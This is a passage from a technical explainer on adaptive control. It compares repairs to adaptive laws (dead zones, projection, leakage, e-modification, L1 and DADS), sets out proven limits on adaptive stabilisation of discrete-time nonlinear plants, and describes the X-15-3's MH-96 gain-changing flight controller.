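The loop also needs time to settle between changes, because switching too quickly among controllers can make the signals grow even if each controller would be stable by itself. Hespanha and colleagues use the theorem that such a switched linear system is stable if the average time between switches, the dwell time, is long enough. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) computes a minimum dwell time from data and uses a fallback controller until there is enough data to certify the learned one.

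Safe switching therefore changes controllers less often, so performance stays poor for longer when the first controller is a bad match. It also assumes the plant stays the same while the engineer collects data and waits for the loop to settle. If a fault changes the plant during that time, the certificate no longer applies, even to the controller already in use.

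## Which repairs keep adaptation stable, and what do they cost?

Changing the controller only between experiments avoids parameter drift, but it leaves the loop with an outdated controller if the plant changes suddenly. Engineers who need continuous adaptation modify the adaptive law instead, mostly by limiting how far or how fast the parameters can move. These modifications usually slow adaptation, leave a permanent tracking error, or require the designer to know a bound in advance.

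We can compare repairs on the scalar loop from earlier sections, dy/dt = a·y + u + d. Its control law is u = −k·y, and its unmodified adaptive law is dk/dt = γ·y². With a = γ = 1, a constant disturbance d = 1 makes the gain k drift upwards forever. But with two neglected lags of 0.1 seconds, the loop is stable only for k between 1 and 16.2. A repair has to stop the drift between those two limits, neither of which the designer knows exactly.

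### Dead zones and gain limits

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small:

dk/dt = γ·y² if |y| > y₀, and dk/dt = 0 otherwise.

With y₀ = 0.2 and d = 1, the gain rises until the error, 1/(k − 1), falls to 0.2. That happens at k = 6, after about 42 seconds if k starts near 1. Without a disturbance, the gain stops at a value above 1 and the error then decays to zero.

The drawback is that errors smaller than y₀ can persist. The threshold cannot always be lowered, because y₀ = 0.05 would need a gain of 21, which destabilises the loop with the two lags. A threshold of 0.2 fails in the same way once the disturbance exceeds about 3, so the designer needs a rough bound on the disturbance. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025) point out in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* that, in adaptive control generally, a dead zone alone gives only local robustness, for limited disturbances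 and limited starting errors. A dead zone also reacts to the instantaneous error, which works poorly for oscillating signals, so Paredes Salazar and Goel used a running average on their vibrating beam.

Projection confines the parameters to a set chosen in advance. With one gain, it is simply a cap:

dk/dt = γ·y² while k < k_max, and dk/dt = 0 at k = k_max.

With several parameters, projection removes the part of the update that would take them out of the allowed set. The Lyapunov proof still holds if the set is convex and contains suitable parameter values, because the removed part would only have moved the parameters away from those values.

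With a cap of 10 and d = 1, the gain reaches the cap in about four minutes and the error settles at 0.11. Without a disturbance, the error still goes to zero. But a cap below 1 would leave this plant unstable, and a cap above 16.2 would not protect the loop with lags. *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, by Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, notes the same dilemma in a simulation of the Rohrs plant: very wide limits can leave the loop unstable, and very narrow ones can make it perform poorly.

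### Leakage

Leakage, or σ-modification, continually pulls the gain back towards zero. Ioannou and Kokotovic introduced it in the work of 1984 that catalogued five kinds of instability. On the scalar loop it gives

dk/dt = γ·(y² − σ·k).

The Lyapunov function from the first section, V = y²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ) with k* = a + m, explains both the benefit and the price. Differentiating it and bounding the cross terms gives

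dV/dt ≤ −(m/2)·y² − (σ/2)·(k − k*)² + d²/(2m) + (σ/2)·k*².

If y or k becomes large, the negative terms outweigh the positive ones and V falls. All signals therefore stay bounded for any bounded disturbance, and the designer doesn't need to know a bound on the disturbance or on a. According to Karafyllis and Krstic, leakage is the only older modification of the adaptive law that doesn't require a known bound on the parameters. But the last term remains even if d is zero, so the proof no longer shows that the error goes to zero.

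In this example, the offset remains even without a disturbance. With σ = 0.1 and d = 1, the loop rests where y = 1/(k − 1) and y² = 0.1k, which gives k = 2.87 and y = 0.54. With d = 0, it can rest only at k = 1 or y = 0. It cannot stay at y = 0, because the gain would leak away and this plant is unstable without feedback. The stable resting point is k = 1 with y = √0.1, or about 0.32. For a plant that is stable by itself (a < 0), the gain can leak to zero harmlessly and the offset disappears.

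| σ | Gain with d = 1 | Error with d = 1 | Error with d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 10.7 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 22.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Less leakage gives a smaller error but a higher gain. In the last row the gain exceeds the limit of 16.2, so the loop with lags would eventually become unstable. The guarantee of boundedness for any disturbance is proved only for the model, so when the plant has dynamics that the model neglects, the choice of σ depends on the size of the disturbance.

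A common variant applies the leak only when the parameters exceed a preset bound. This removes the offset if the bound is large enough, but the designer has to know such a bound, as with projection.

### Leakage can cause bursts

Leakage removes useful learning along with useless drift. Suppose the disturbance of 1 acts long enough for the gain k to reach 2.87, then stops. The error dies away within seconds, and without it k decays by about 10 per cent a second. After about eleven seconds k falls below 1 and the loop becomes unstable, but by then y has fallen to about 0.0001 and takes time to grow.

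The error stays below 0.01 for about 20 seconds. It then grows to a peak of about 0.85, roughly 29 seconds after the disturbance stopped, before the adaptive law restores the gain. This burst is larger than the error of 0.54 during the disturbance. Smaller swings follow as the loop settles at 0.32. A small remaining disturbance would make the burst earlier and smaller, because the gain would have less time to leak.

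Liu Hsu and Ramon Costa reported bursting under leakage in 1987, in *Bursting Phenomena in Continuous-Time Adaptive Systems with a σ-Modification*. Their finding does not contradict the stability proof, because signals can burst while staying bounded. The burst above needs no noise, unlike those in Anderson's examples, because the adaptive law itself moves the gain.

### e-modification

Narendra and Annaswamy proposed a remedy in 1987, which makes the leak proportional to the size of the error:

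dk/dt = γ·(y² − μ·|y|·k).

When the error is zero, the leak stops and the controller keeps what it has learned. With μ = 0.1 and d = 1, the loop rests at k = 3.70 and y = 0.37. If the disturbance then stops, the error decays to zero while the gain stays near 3.7, so the burst does not occur.

This loop may still not regulate exactly, because without a disturbance it has a second stable resting point at k = 1 and |y| = 0.1, although only motions that start within about 0.1 of that point settle there. When disturbances persist, the proof again guarantees only bounded errors, not zero error. The designer also has to choose μ, usually by trial and error.

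The next table compares the repairs on the loop without lags. The last column assumes that there is no disturbance and that y = 1 and k = 0 at the start.

| Adaptive law | Gain with d = 1 | Error with d = 1 | Final error with d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | grows without limit | tends to 0 | 0 |
| Dead zone, y₀ = 0.2 | 6 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Cap at 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.1 | 2.87 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
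| e-modification, μ = 0.1 | 3.70 | 0.37 | 0 |

The cap looks best here mainly because 10 happens to suit this plant. If a were 12, the capped loop would diverge, while leakage would still keep the signals bounded in the loop without lags.

### Normalisation and added excitation

Normalisation prevents the MIT rule's instability under large commands by dividing the update by a measure of signal size:

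dkc/dt = −g·e·ym/(1 + ym²).

In the earlier example with g = 0.5, the loop gain under a constant command R was K = 0.5·R², and the stability limit was K = 1. Normalisation changes the loop gain to K = 0.5·R²/(1 + R²), which stays below 0.5 however large the command is. The command of 2 that destabilised the original loop now gives K = 0.4. Correcting the gain at a command of 0.1 still takes about 200 seconds, because normalisation barely changes K when the command is small.

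For the same reason, it does not stop the drift in the scalar loop, where the error is small. It can also make adaptation too slow when the plant is diverging. In the first section, with a = 3 and γ = 1, y started at 1, k started at 0, and y peaked at 3.2. If the law becomes dk/dt = y²/(1 + y²), the gain can rise by at most 1 per second. It needs at least three seconds to reach 3, and by then y is at least e^4.5, or about 90.

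Designs meant to tolerate neglected dynamics also include a filtered record of past inputs and outputs in the divisor, so the designer needs to know roughly how quickly those dynamics decay.

Added excitation leaves the adaptive law unchanged and adds a probing signal p(t) to the input, so that u = −k·y + p(t). In laws that estimate the plant's parameters, enough excitation keeps the parameter errors small when the disturbances are small, but the probing signal also disturbs the plant. The designer has to know how many parameters are unknown and at which frequencies the model is accurate.

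Excitation does not help the scalar law, because the law never estimates the parameter a. A slow probe of amplitude 1 causes the same drift as a constant disturbance of 1, but half as fast.

### NASA's modification on the Rohrs plant

Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, presents a damping term developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, called optimal control modification. It comes from treating adaptation as the problem of minimising the tracking error, with the error kept a certain distance away from zero. On the scalar loop, with a reference model whose pole is at −1, it becomes

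dk/dt = γ·y²·(1 − ν·k).

The leak is proportional to y², so it vanishes faster than the leak in e-modification when the error is small. The gain can never rise past 1/ν, a soft cap that equals 10 when ν = 0.1. For a = 1, Nguyen's formula gives a largest permissible ν of 1, at which the cap would be just high enough to stabilise the plant. The designer therefore needs a bound on the uncertainty for plants that the unknown dynamics can destabilise.

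In the Rohrs example the modified laws are

dky/dt = γ·(y·e − ν·y²·ky) and dkr/dt = γ·(r·e − ν·r²·kr),

where e is now the model's output minus the plant's. If adaptation is very fast, the terms in brackets stay close to zero, so both ky·y and kr·r approach e/ν. The control input becomes u = 2·(ym − y)/ν, which is a fixed linear feedback, and ordinary methods can calculate its stability margin. The poles satisfy

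s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 916/ν = 0.

This is the earlier polynomial with ky replaced by −2/ν, so the limit of ky = −17 becomes a minimum ν of 0.117. A larger ν gives a larger phase margin. For a constant command, the output settles at 4/(4 + ν) times the command.

| ν | Phase margin | Output for a constant command of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.117 | 0° | 0.97 |
| 0.426 | 45° | 0.90 |
| 1 | about 78° | 0.80 |

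Nguyen simulated the loop with ν = 0.426 under the command that had destabilised the original controller. The loop was stable and closely matched the calculated response, but it no longer achieved exact tracking. Leakage and e-modification can also stabilise this plant, but designers have to find suitable settings for them by trial and error.

The calculation of ν has a weakness as an answer to Rohrs and colleagues because it uses the plant's full transfer function, including the factor the designer was supposed not to know. Without that factor, a designer could still choose a generous ν, but could not calculate that the minimum was 0.117.

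Nguyen's example with a time delay shows how a repair can trade tracking accuracy for tolerance to delay. With the unmodified law and very fast adaptation, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilised a simple first-order loop. Optimal control modification with ν = 0.2 let the loop tolerate delays up to 0.28 seconds, but the output settled at 1.5 when the command was 1. The output was 1.28 with leakage and 1.00 with e-modification, both with a coefficient of 0.2. These results do not rank the three laws, because the coefficient has a different meaning in each. When Nguyen doubled the command, the output under optimal control modification also doubled, as it would in a linear loop. The other two loops responded less predictably, and e-modification produced oscillations whose frequency and amplitude changed with the command.

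### L1 adaptive control

Another approach, L1 adaptive control, allows fast adaptation but keeps its fast signals away from the plant. Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao developed it in the 2000s. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) describes the method as separating estimation from control and providing guarantees about transients.

To see how it works, choose a desired pole at −m and write the scalar plant as

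dy/dt = −m·y + u + η, with η = (a + m)·y + d.

Everything unknown is now in η. The controller has three parts:

1. A predictor simulates dŷ/dt = −m·ŷ + u + η̂, where η̂ is an estimate of η.
2. A fast adaptive law changes the estimates of a and d, from which the controller computes η̂, to keep ŷ close to y.
3. A low-pass filter passes −η̂ to the plant as du/dt = −ω·(u + η̂).

Without the filter, u would equal −η̂, and every fast movement of the estimate would reach the actuator. The filter's bandwidth ω limits the control signal to slower movements, where the designer trusts the model. The adaptation can then be as fast as the computer allows, which is limited because very fast adaptation needs a short time step.

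The method is named after the L1 norm, which is the integral of the absolute value of a system's response to a brief impulse. The usual stability condition is that the L1 norm of s/((s + ω)(s + m)), multiplied by the largest possible size of a + m, is less than 1. If m = 2 and a may be as large as 1, ω must be above about 2.4 radians per second. The designer therefore needs a bound on the unknown parameter a.

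A wider filter cancels disturbances faster but reduces the stability margin. With fast adaptation, m = 2 and a = 1, the loop with the two neglected lags is stable only for ω between about 2.0 and 7.9 radians per second. The trade-off between performance and robustness now depends on the filter instead of the adaptation gain.

### Is it a fixed controller in disguise?

Critics objected that the benefits of L1 adaptive control come entirely from its filter. In 2014, Ioannou, Annaswamy and five co-authors challenged the method's robustness claims in *L1-Adaptive Control: Stability, Robustness, and Interpretations*. Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley put the objection bluntly in the title of their 2016 article, *Adaptation Is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*.

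The scalar example is enough to check the central point. The predictor's equation says that u + η̂ = dŷ/dt + m·ŷ. Substituting this into the filter gives

du/dt = −ω·(dŷ/dt + m·ŷ),

and integrating from a start at rest gives

u = −ω·(ŷ + m·∫ŷ dt).

The estimates have disappeared, leaving a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the standard type in industry, with constant gains ω and ω·m. It acts on the predicted output ŷ instead of the measured output y, but fast adaptation makes the two almost equal. An engineer could connect this controller directly to y and leave out the predictor and the adaptive law. With ω = 10, m = 2 and a = 1, its poles without the neglected lags would be at −4 and −5, and it would remove a constant disturbance completely without any drifting gain.

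Gahlawat and colleagues defend the method by emphasising that its bounds hold during the transient as well as in the long run, a guarantee that classical adaptive control does not offer. They also list successful uses on a NASA subscale transport aircraft, a Learjet and uncrewed aircraft. On this view, linear behaviour under fast adaptation is acceptable, because the purpose was to make an uncertain plant behave predictably. Nguyen likewise presents the linear limit of optimal control modification as an advantage, because stability margins can then be calculated.

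This defence shows that the method can be useful, but it does not refute the algebra. A well-designed PI controller can also have transient guarantees and fly successfully. To show that the adaptation matters, a flight test would have to compare the L1 controller with the fixed controller it approximates, at the same bandwidth. The critics' description is accurate for the basic design with fast adaptation. If adaptation is slow, ŷ differs from y and the estimates affect the response. Designs with other predictors or filters need their own analysis.

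If they are right, the method's good behaviour is also only weak evidence that fast adaptation is safe, because the loop is only as robust as the equivalent fixed controller.

### Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression

Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression (DADS) adapts only a single gain and does not identify the plant. As in the scalar loop with a dead zone, the controller raises the gain only until the error is small enough.

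Karafyllis and Krstic start from a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the plant is from its target. The designer chooses a tolerance ε. The gain is ρ = κ + e^z, where κ is a positive constant and z is the controller's only internal state:

dz/dt = Γ·e^(−z)·max(V − ε, 0).

The gain ρ follows dρ/dt = Γ·max(V − ε, 0), so it grows while V exceeds the threshold ε and never falls. The feedback includes nonlinear damping that strengthens as the state or ρ grows. The proof uses this damping to show that the combined effect of disturbances and unknown parameters on V shrinks at least as fast as 1/ρ. Once the gain is large enough, V falls towards ε and the gain's growth slows towards zero.

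The theorem guarantees that V ends at or below ε and that the gain approaches a finite limit. This holds for any bounded disturbances and parameters, including time-varying parameters, and the designer does not need to know the bounds. Karafyllis and Krstic state that no earlier method achieved this combination. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain*, which presented the 2023 version of the method, uses an example to show that the guarantee fails without the dead zone.

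The conditions are less demanding than those of the 1970s proofs in some respects, but they are still substantial:

- The designer knows the sign of the input's effect, though not its size.
- A known feedback would stabilise the plant if there were no disturbances and the parameters were known.
- The uncertainty enters where the input could cancel it, which is called the matching condition. Versions for "strict-feedback" plants, which are chains of stages that each drive the next, relax this condition.
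- The controller measures the state of the plant, or at least the part that the feedback uses.

*Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2025) allows some unmodelled dynamics, namely unmeasured ones that are driven by the plant's state and feed back into it. The strength of these dynamics may be unknown, but they must be stable in a suitable sense. One example is a diffusion process described by a partial differential equation. An unmeasured actuator lag, as in the Rohrs example, does not fit this form because it lies between the controller and the plant. This exclusion matters in the scalar loop with two lags, where a dead zone of 0.05 drives the gain past 16.2 and nothing brings it down again.

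The published comparisons disagree about how much control effort the repairs need. Karafyllis and Krstic simulated a plant with two states, an input coefficient of only 0.01 and the disturbance 2·sin(t). DADS brought the state close to zero, a design with leakage did not, and a design without leakage drifted. DADS also needed less control effort. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) reports a similar advantage over leakage.

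*Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (Karafyllis, Aslanidis and Krstic, 2026) compares deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression (DADS) with a leakage-based design from 1998. Both controllers kept the output within the target of 0.25, but in the first second the control input peaked at about 1,652 with DADS and 153 with the older design. After that the two inputs were very similar. When the constant disturbance on the unmeasured dynamics rose from 0.5 to 2, DADS met the target without retuning and the older controller missed it.

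A peak of 1,652 from starting values of 1 would saturate most actuators, and the theorem assumes the plant receives whatever input the controller computes. The final gain also depends on disturbances and parameters the designer does not know, so the designer cannot tell beforehand how strong an actuator the controller will need. Because the gain never falls, one severe disturbance leaves it high permanently.

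Rathnayake and Geng (2026), in *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting*, applied DADS to inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid and can tolerate only 1.2 to 2 times their rated current. They added a safety filter that changes the controller's command when the current would exceed its limit, and it works with any reasonably smooth controller. But their proof that the adaptive gains stay bounded assumes that the filter acts only a finite number of times and for a finite total time, because the error can keep growing while the filter overrides the controller, and the gain grows with the error.

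In their simulations, the inverter recovered faster from current limiting with DADS than with a conventional PI controller. The comparisons with leakage were also simulated, and no hardware test of DADS appears to have been published. Karafyllis and colleagues list two open tasks. The first is to develop a version for plants with only one measured output, which would need an observer to reconstruct the rest of the state. The second is to compare DADS in detail with methods other than leakage.

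## Are there systems that no adaptive controller can stabilise?

Each repair in the previous section works only under certain conditions, but a better design may remove some of those conditions. For example, the proofs of the late 1970s required the designer to know the sign of the plant's gain. Theorists later found adaptive controllers that don't need this knowledge, because they try larger and larger gains of alternating sign until one works. Other limits apply to every possible controller, and theorists have proved several of these for plants that run in discrete time steps, including plants with only one unknown number.

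### One unknown coefficient

The standard example is

y(t+1) = a·|y(t)|^b·sgn(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where sgn(y) is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of y. With b = 3, the first term is simply a·y³. The controller knows the exponent b but not the coefficient a, which can lie anywhere in a given interval. The disturbance w never exceeds W in size.

If a were known, a controller could cancel the first term at every step and leave only the disturbance, so each plant of this kind can be controlled individually. It is harder to find one controller that keeps y bounded for every a in the interval, every starting value and every permitted disturbance. Such a controller exists if and only if b is less than 4.

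Guo proved this in 1997 for Gaussian disturbances. In a 2002 survey, *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, Guo calls the result somewhat surprising because nothing in the problem suggests the number 4. Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, proved the same limit for bounded disturbances, and the limit holds even when the bound is known in advance.

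### Where the number 4 comes from

Suppose the controller estimates a from its last observation, as if there had been no disturbance. The estimate is then wrong by at most W/|y(t−1)|^b. The controller uses it to cancel the first term, which leaves the estimation error multiplied by |y(t)|^b. In the worst case,

|y(t+1)| ≈ W·(|y(t)|/|y(t−1)|)^b.

Write x for log|y| and leave out the constant log W. Then

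x(t+1) = b·(x(t) − x(t−1)).

This has solutions of the form z^t if z² − bz + b = 0, so z = (b ± √(b² − 4b))/2. When b is 4 or more, both roots are real and greater than 1, and x can grow at every step. When b is less than 4, the roots are complex and x oscillates, so it must eventually fall.

The table shows the worst case for W = 1 when the first two outputs are 10 and 100. The controller is Li and Xie's, which estimates a from the largest earlier output. While the output is growing, the largest earlier output is the most recent one.

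| Exponent b | Successive outputs, as powers of ten |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 0 |
| 3.5 | 1, 2, 3.5, 5.3, 6.1, 3.1, 0 |
| 3.9 | 1, 2, 3.9, 7.4, 13.7, …, 137, 129, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, doubling for ever |

With b = 3.9 the loop counts as stable, although the output reaches 10^137 before it recovers.

Here the measurements become more informative as the output grows, unlike in parameter drift and bursting, which arise because the measurements contain too little information. In the last row, the error in the estimate of a falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶, yet the output diverges because the plant amplifies each remaining error faster than the error shrinks. Without a disturbance, a single measurement would determine a exactly and the limit would disappear. Some earlier controllers worked for every b in noise-free models, but Li and Xie's theorem implies that for b of 4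 or more they can fail however small the disturbance is.

### From one controller to every controller

The calculation above covers only one way of using the data. Another controller might combine all its observations or choose inputs that reveal more about *a*. The calculation also leaves out the constants, which determine how large the output must be before it can grow without bound.

Li and Xie's proof covers every controller by choosing the plant and the disturbance in response to the controller's inputs:

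1. Whatever the first input is, at least a quarter of the possible values of a lead to a large output.
2. That output narrows down a, but because of the disturbance, an interval at least W/|y(0)|^b wide still fits the data.
3. The same argument applies to the narrower interval and the new output, and so on without end.

The intervals converge to a value of a that, with a permitted sequence of disturbances, fits every observation. If b is at least 4 and the starting value is large enough, this plant diverges under this controller. With b = 4, W = 1 and an initial interval of width 1, a starting value of 8 is enough. The next two outputs are at least 512 and about 2.1 million.

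The theorem rules out a guarantee for every starting point, but operation may still be safe from small starting values. Suppose b = 4, W = 0.1 and a is between 0 and 1. The fixed law u = −0.5·|y|⁴·sgn(y) keeps the next output within 0.5·|y|⁴ + 0.1 of zero, so any output that starts within 1.2 of zero stays there without adaptation.

For Gaussian disturbances, which have no upper limit, Guo proved that when b is 4 or more, the system has a positive probability of diverging under any controller. When b is less than 4, a standard least-squares controller stabilises the system, and its total squared error beyond the unavoidable noise grows only as the logarithm of time.

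### When the exponent is unknown too

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, made b unknown as well. One observation is then not enough, because a larger exponent with a smaller coefficient can produce the same output. The controller needs two observations at different sizes of y. When the output is growing, the older observation is much less accurate, and its error dominates. The recurrence becomes

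x(t+1) = b·(x(t) − x(t−2)).

If x grows by a factor z at each step, then b = z³/(z² − 1). For z greater than 1, the right-hand side has a minimum of 3√3/2, or about 2.6, at z = √3, so x cannot grow by a constant factor when b is smaller than that. If a is the only unknown, the same calculation gives b = z²/(z − 1), which has a minimum of 4 at z = 2.

Liu proved that 3√3/2 is the exact limit on the exponent for a plant whose coefficient and exponent may both differ slightly from their nominal values. If the nominal exponent is at or above this limit, no controller can stabilise every nearby plant, however small the range of uncertainty. Below the limit, Liu's controller keeps track of every pair of coefficient and exponent values that fits the data, selects the pairs with the largest exponent, and cancels the midpoint of their predictions.

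If the exponent belongs to a known finite list, the limit is 4 again. A suitable controller therefore exists if the exponent is either 3.0 or 3.1, but not if it can be anywhere between them, even though the uncertainty spans 0.1 in both cases. With only two candidates, the wrong one is off by 0.1, which causes an obvious prediction error once y is large. The controller can then discard it and has only a left to estimate. If the exponent can be anywhere in the interval, there are always wrong values close enough to the true one to fit all the data so far, but they may still predict the next, larger output badly.

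Replacing the interval with a fine grid of candidates would not help, because the theorem for lists requires the true exponent to be on the list. A finite set of controllers was enough for the linear plants in multiple-model adaptive control, but here plants with nearly equal exponents behave very differently once y is large enough.

### An unknown input gain and several coefficients

*A New Critical Case for Adaptive Nonlinear Stabilization* (Li and Guo, 2008) replaces u with g·u, where g is unknown but not zero. This lowers the limit for b from 4 to 3. The controller must also estimate the effect of its own input, and the first recurrence has b + 1 in place of b.

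Liu (2026), in *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, gives the exact condition for any number of power terms with unknown coefficients and an unknown input gain. For two terms with exponents b₁ > b₂ and a known gain, earlier work had shown that

x³ − (x − 1)·(b₁·x + b₂)

must be positive for every x between 1 and b₁. With exponents 3 and 2, it is −0.07 at x = 1.9. No controller can therefore stabilise every plant of the form a·y³ + c·y² when both coefficients are unknown, although either term alone is well within the limit of 4. According to Guo's survey, with enough unknown coefficients, any growth faster than linear can make stabilisation impossible.

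### Plants without a known formula

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, considered the plant y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1), where the function f is unknown. The controller is given only a Lipschitz bound L on f, meaning that the slope between any two points on its graph is at most L in magnitude. They proved that a stabilising controller exists if and only if L is less than 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91.

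Their controller predicts f(y) from the earlier output closest to the present one. If none is close enough, it aims the next output at the middle of the range covered so far, so that later predictions will have data nearby. Let R(t) be the width of that range. If the latest output widened the range by R(t) − R(t−1), the prediction may be wrong by L times that amount. The next output can miss the middle by the same distance, and only the part beyond half of R(t) widens the range again. Ignoring the disturbance,

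R(t+1) = R(t) + L·(R(t) − R(t−1)) − R(t)/2.

The characteristic equation is z² − (L + ½)·z + L = 0. For L above 1, its roots are real exactly when L is at least 3/2 + √2, in which case the range can grow forever.

Knowing the form of the plant can matter more than having a tight bound on its slope. If f(y) = a·y and a may be anywhere between −100 and 100, a controller can stabilise the plant even when the slope is far above 2.91, because the value of a measured at one output holds at every other. When f is arbitrary, measuring it at one output gives little information about its values at distant outputs. Xie and Guo showed that the limit rises if f has a known symmetry, so that f(y) determines f(−y). They also pointed out that approximating f with a neural network does not remove the difficulty, because such approximations are reliable only within a bounded range and the controller would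 first have to keep the output in that range.

### Why sampling matters

In continuous time, a controller can overpower a fast-growing term without learning its coefficient. For the plant dy/dt = a·y³ + u + w, the feedback u = −y⁵ keeps y bounded for any a, because y⁵ outweighs a·y³ once y is large. This method is called nonlinear damping. In discrete time the same feedback overshoots. If y is 10 and a is 1, the next output is about −99,000. Li and Guo give the loss of nonlinear damping as one reason why adaptive control is harder in discrete time.

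A digital controller usually holds its input constant between samples. Suppose it samples the continuous plant dx/dt = f(x) + u every h seconds, where f is unknown but never exceeds L·|x| plus a constant. Guo's survey reports that a stabilising controller exists if L·h is less than log 4, or about 1.39. *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback* (Ren, Cheng and Guo, 2014) gives a limit of about 4.76, above which no controller works for every such plant. Its theorems do not settle the cases in between. If L is 2 per second, sampling every 0.69 seconds is fast enough and sampling every 2.4 seconds is too slow. A controller that takes 100 samples a second has L·h = 0.02, far below both limits.

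Faster sampling is not always enough if f grows faster than linearly. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that under Brownian noise, a continuous random disturbance, some of these plants cannot be stabilised by any sampled controller, even if f is known. *High-Probability Sampled-Data Stabilization of General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the signals stay finite under continuous feedback but can become infinite in an arbitrarily short time under sampled feedback. The paper therefore aims for stability with high probability instead of certainty.

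### Which practical plants are within the limits?

Most self-tuning controllers assume a linear plant with constant parameters. Such a plant has an exponent of 1, so the limits on growth do not affect it. Guo (2019), in *Feedback and Uncertainty*, quotes Lennart Ljung's estimate that engineers have used the self-tuning concept to design many thousands of working loops. Air drag grows roughly as the square of speed, so its exponent of about 2 is below even the limit of 2.6. Xie and Guo add that engineers usually know something about a plant's structure, and that any bounded f meets their condition.

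Liu's example of a practical plant beyond the limit is less convincing. A body moves through a fluid damper whose force grows as an unknown power of the speed, and the theorem rules out stabilisation when the exponent is 2.6 or more. But the theorem applies to a discrete approximation that holds the damper's force constant during each time step. At high speed in this approximation, the damper reverses the body's motion and leaves it moving faster than before. A real damper only slows the body down, so the body's speed stays bounded under a bounded disturbance even without control. The limits apply to a sampled plant only if its discrete model remains accurate at large outputs.

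Linear plants can also be beyond control if their parameters change unpredictably. Guo describes a plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1) in which a switches between two values with probability p at each step. A controller can keep the mean square of x bounded only if

(a₁ − a₂)²·p·(1 − p) < 1.

The two values must differ by less than 2 when p = 0.5, but can differ by up to about 10 when p = 0.01. The controller has to choose its input before it can detect whether a has switched, and even perfect knowledge of the past does not remove that uncertainty.

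### Objectives the plant cannot meet

Designers usually want a fast and accurate response as well as stability, but the real plant may not allow it. Anderson and Gevers count this among the fundamental problems of adaptive control, because nobody can know beforehand whether an objective is practical for an unknown plant. *Challenges of adaptive control* concludes that any adaptive algorithm has to deal with the possibility that the objective is impractical.

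The simplest adaptive loop from the first section cannot detect when no gain will stabilise its plant. Suppose its input reaches the plant 0.5 seconds late. The feedback u = −k·y can stabilise the plant dy/dt = a·y + u only if a times the delay is less than 1, so a must be below 2. If a is 3, no gain works, but the adaptive law dk/dt = γ·y² keeps raising k anyway. With a cap on k, the controller could report a problem when k reaches the cap and the error is still large. The windsurfer approach has a stopping rule of this kind, and the bandwidth at which it stops gives the engineer an estimate of the achievable performance.

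It is often impractical to run an algorithm until its objective is proved unattainable. In the table of worst cases, the outputs for b = 3.9 and b = 4 are similar for the first few steps, and the loop with b = 3.9 recovers only after its output reaches 10^137. A practical controller has to stop at a limit set by the equipment, even though this will sometimes shut down a loop that would have recovered.

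## What happened when adaptive controllers flew aircraft?

The X-15 was a rocket aeroplane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968 to study very fast flight. Only one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller. It made 65 flights, some above 100 kilometres, and broke up on the last, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Engineers still disagree about how much the adaptation contributed to the accident.

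### A controller that looked for the edge of instability

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The pilot climbed under rocket power, coasted over the top and glided back to land, usually within about 12 minutes. At low altitude, a few degrees of tail movement turned the aircraft sharply, but near the top of a high flight the same movement had almost no effect. The first two X-15s had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third had the MH-96, a controller made by Minneapolis-Honeywell, which adjusted its own gains in pitch, roll and yaw.

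In pitch it worked as follows:

1. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, with a time constant of half a second.
2. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by an adjustable gain K and used the result to move the tail.
3. A filter picked out any oscillation near the frequency at which the loop was expected to become unstable.
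4. If this oscillation was smaller than a preset level, a device called the gain changer raised K. If it was larger, the gain changer lowered K.

A simplified loop shows why this could work without measuring airspeed or altitude. Let q be the pitch rate and δ the angle of the tail surface, and suppose that dq/dt = M·δ, where M is the control effectiveness. Let the servo and the actuator each add a lag with time constant τ. For constant K, the poles satisfy

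s·(τs + 1)² + K·M = 0.

The loop is stable if K·M is less than 2/τ, and at that limit it oscillates at 1/τ radians per second. With τ = 0.1 seconds, the limit is K·M = 20 per second and the frequency is 10 radians per second. The frequency does not depend on M, so one filter can detect the oscillation at any altitude. A gain changer that keeps the loop at the limit makes K inversely proportional to M, so the aircraft responds to the stick the same way in thick and thin air.

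The drawback is that the loop has almost no gain margin. The MH-96's designers accepted this deliberately, whereas the earlier adaptive laws lost their margins through errors or drift. The MH-96's safety therefore depended on the gain changer detecting the oscillation.

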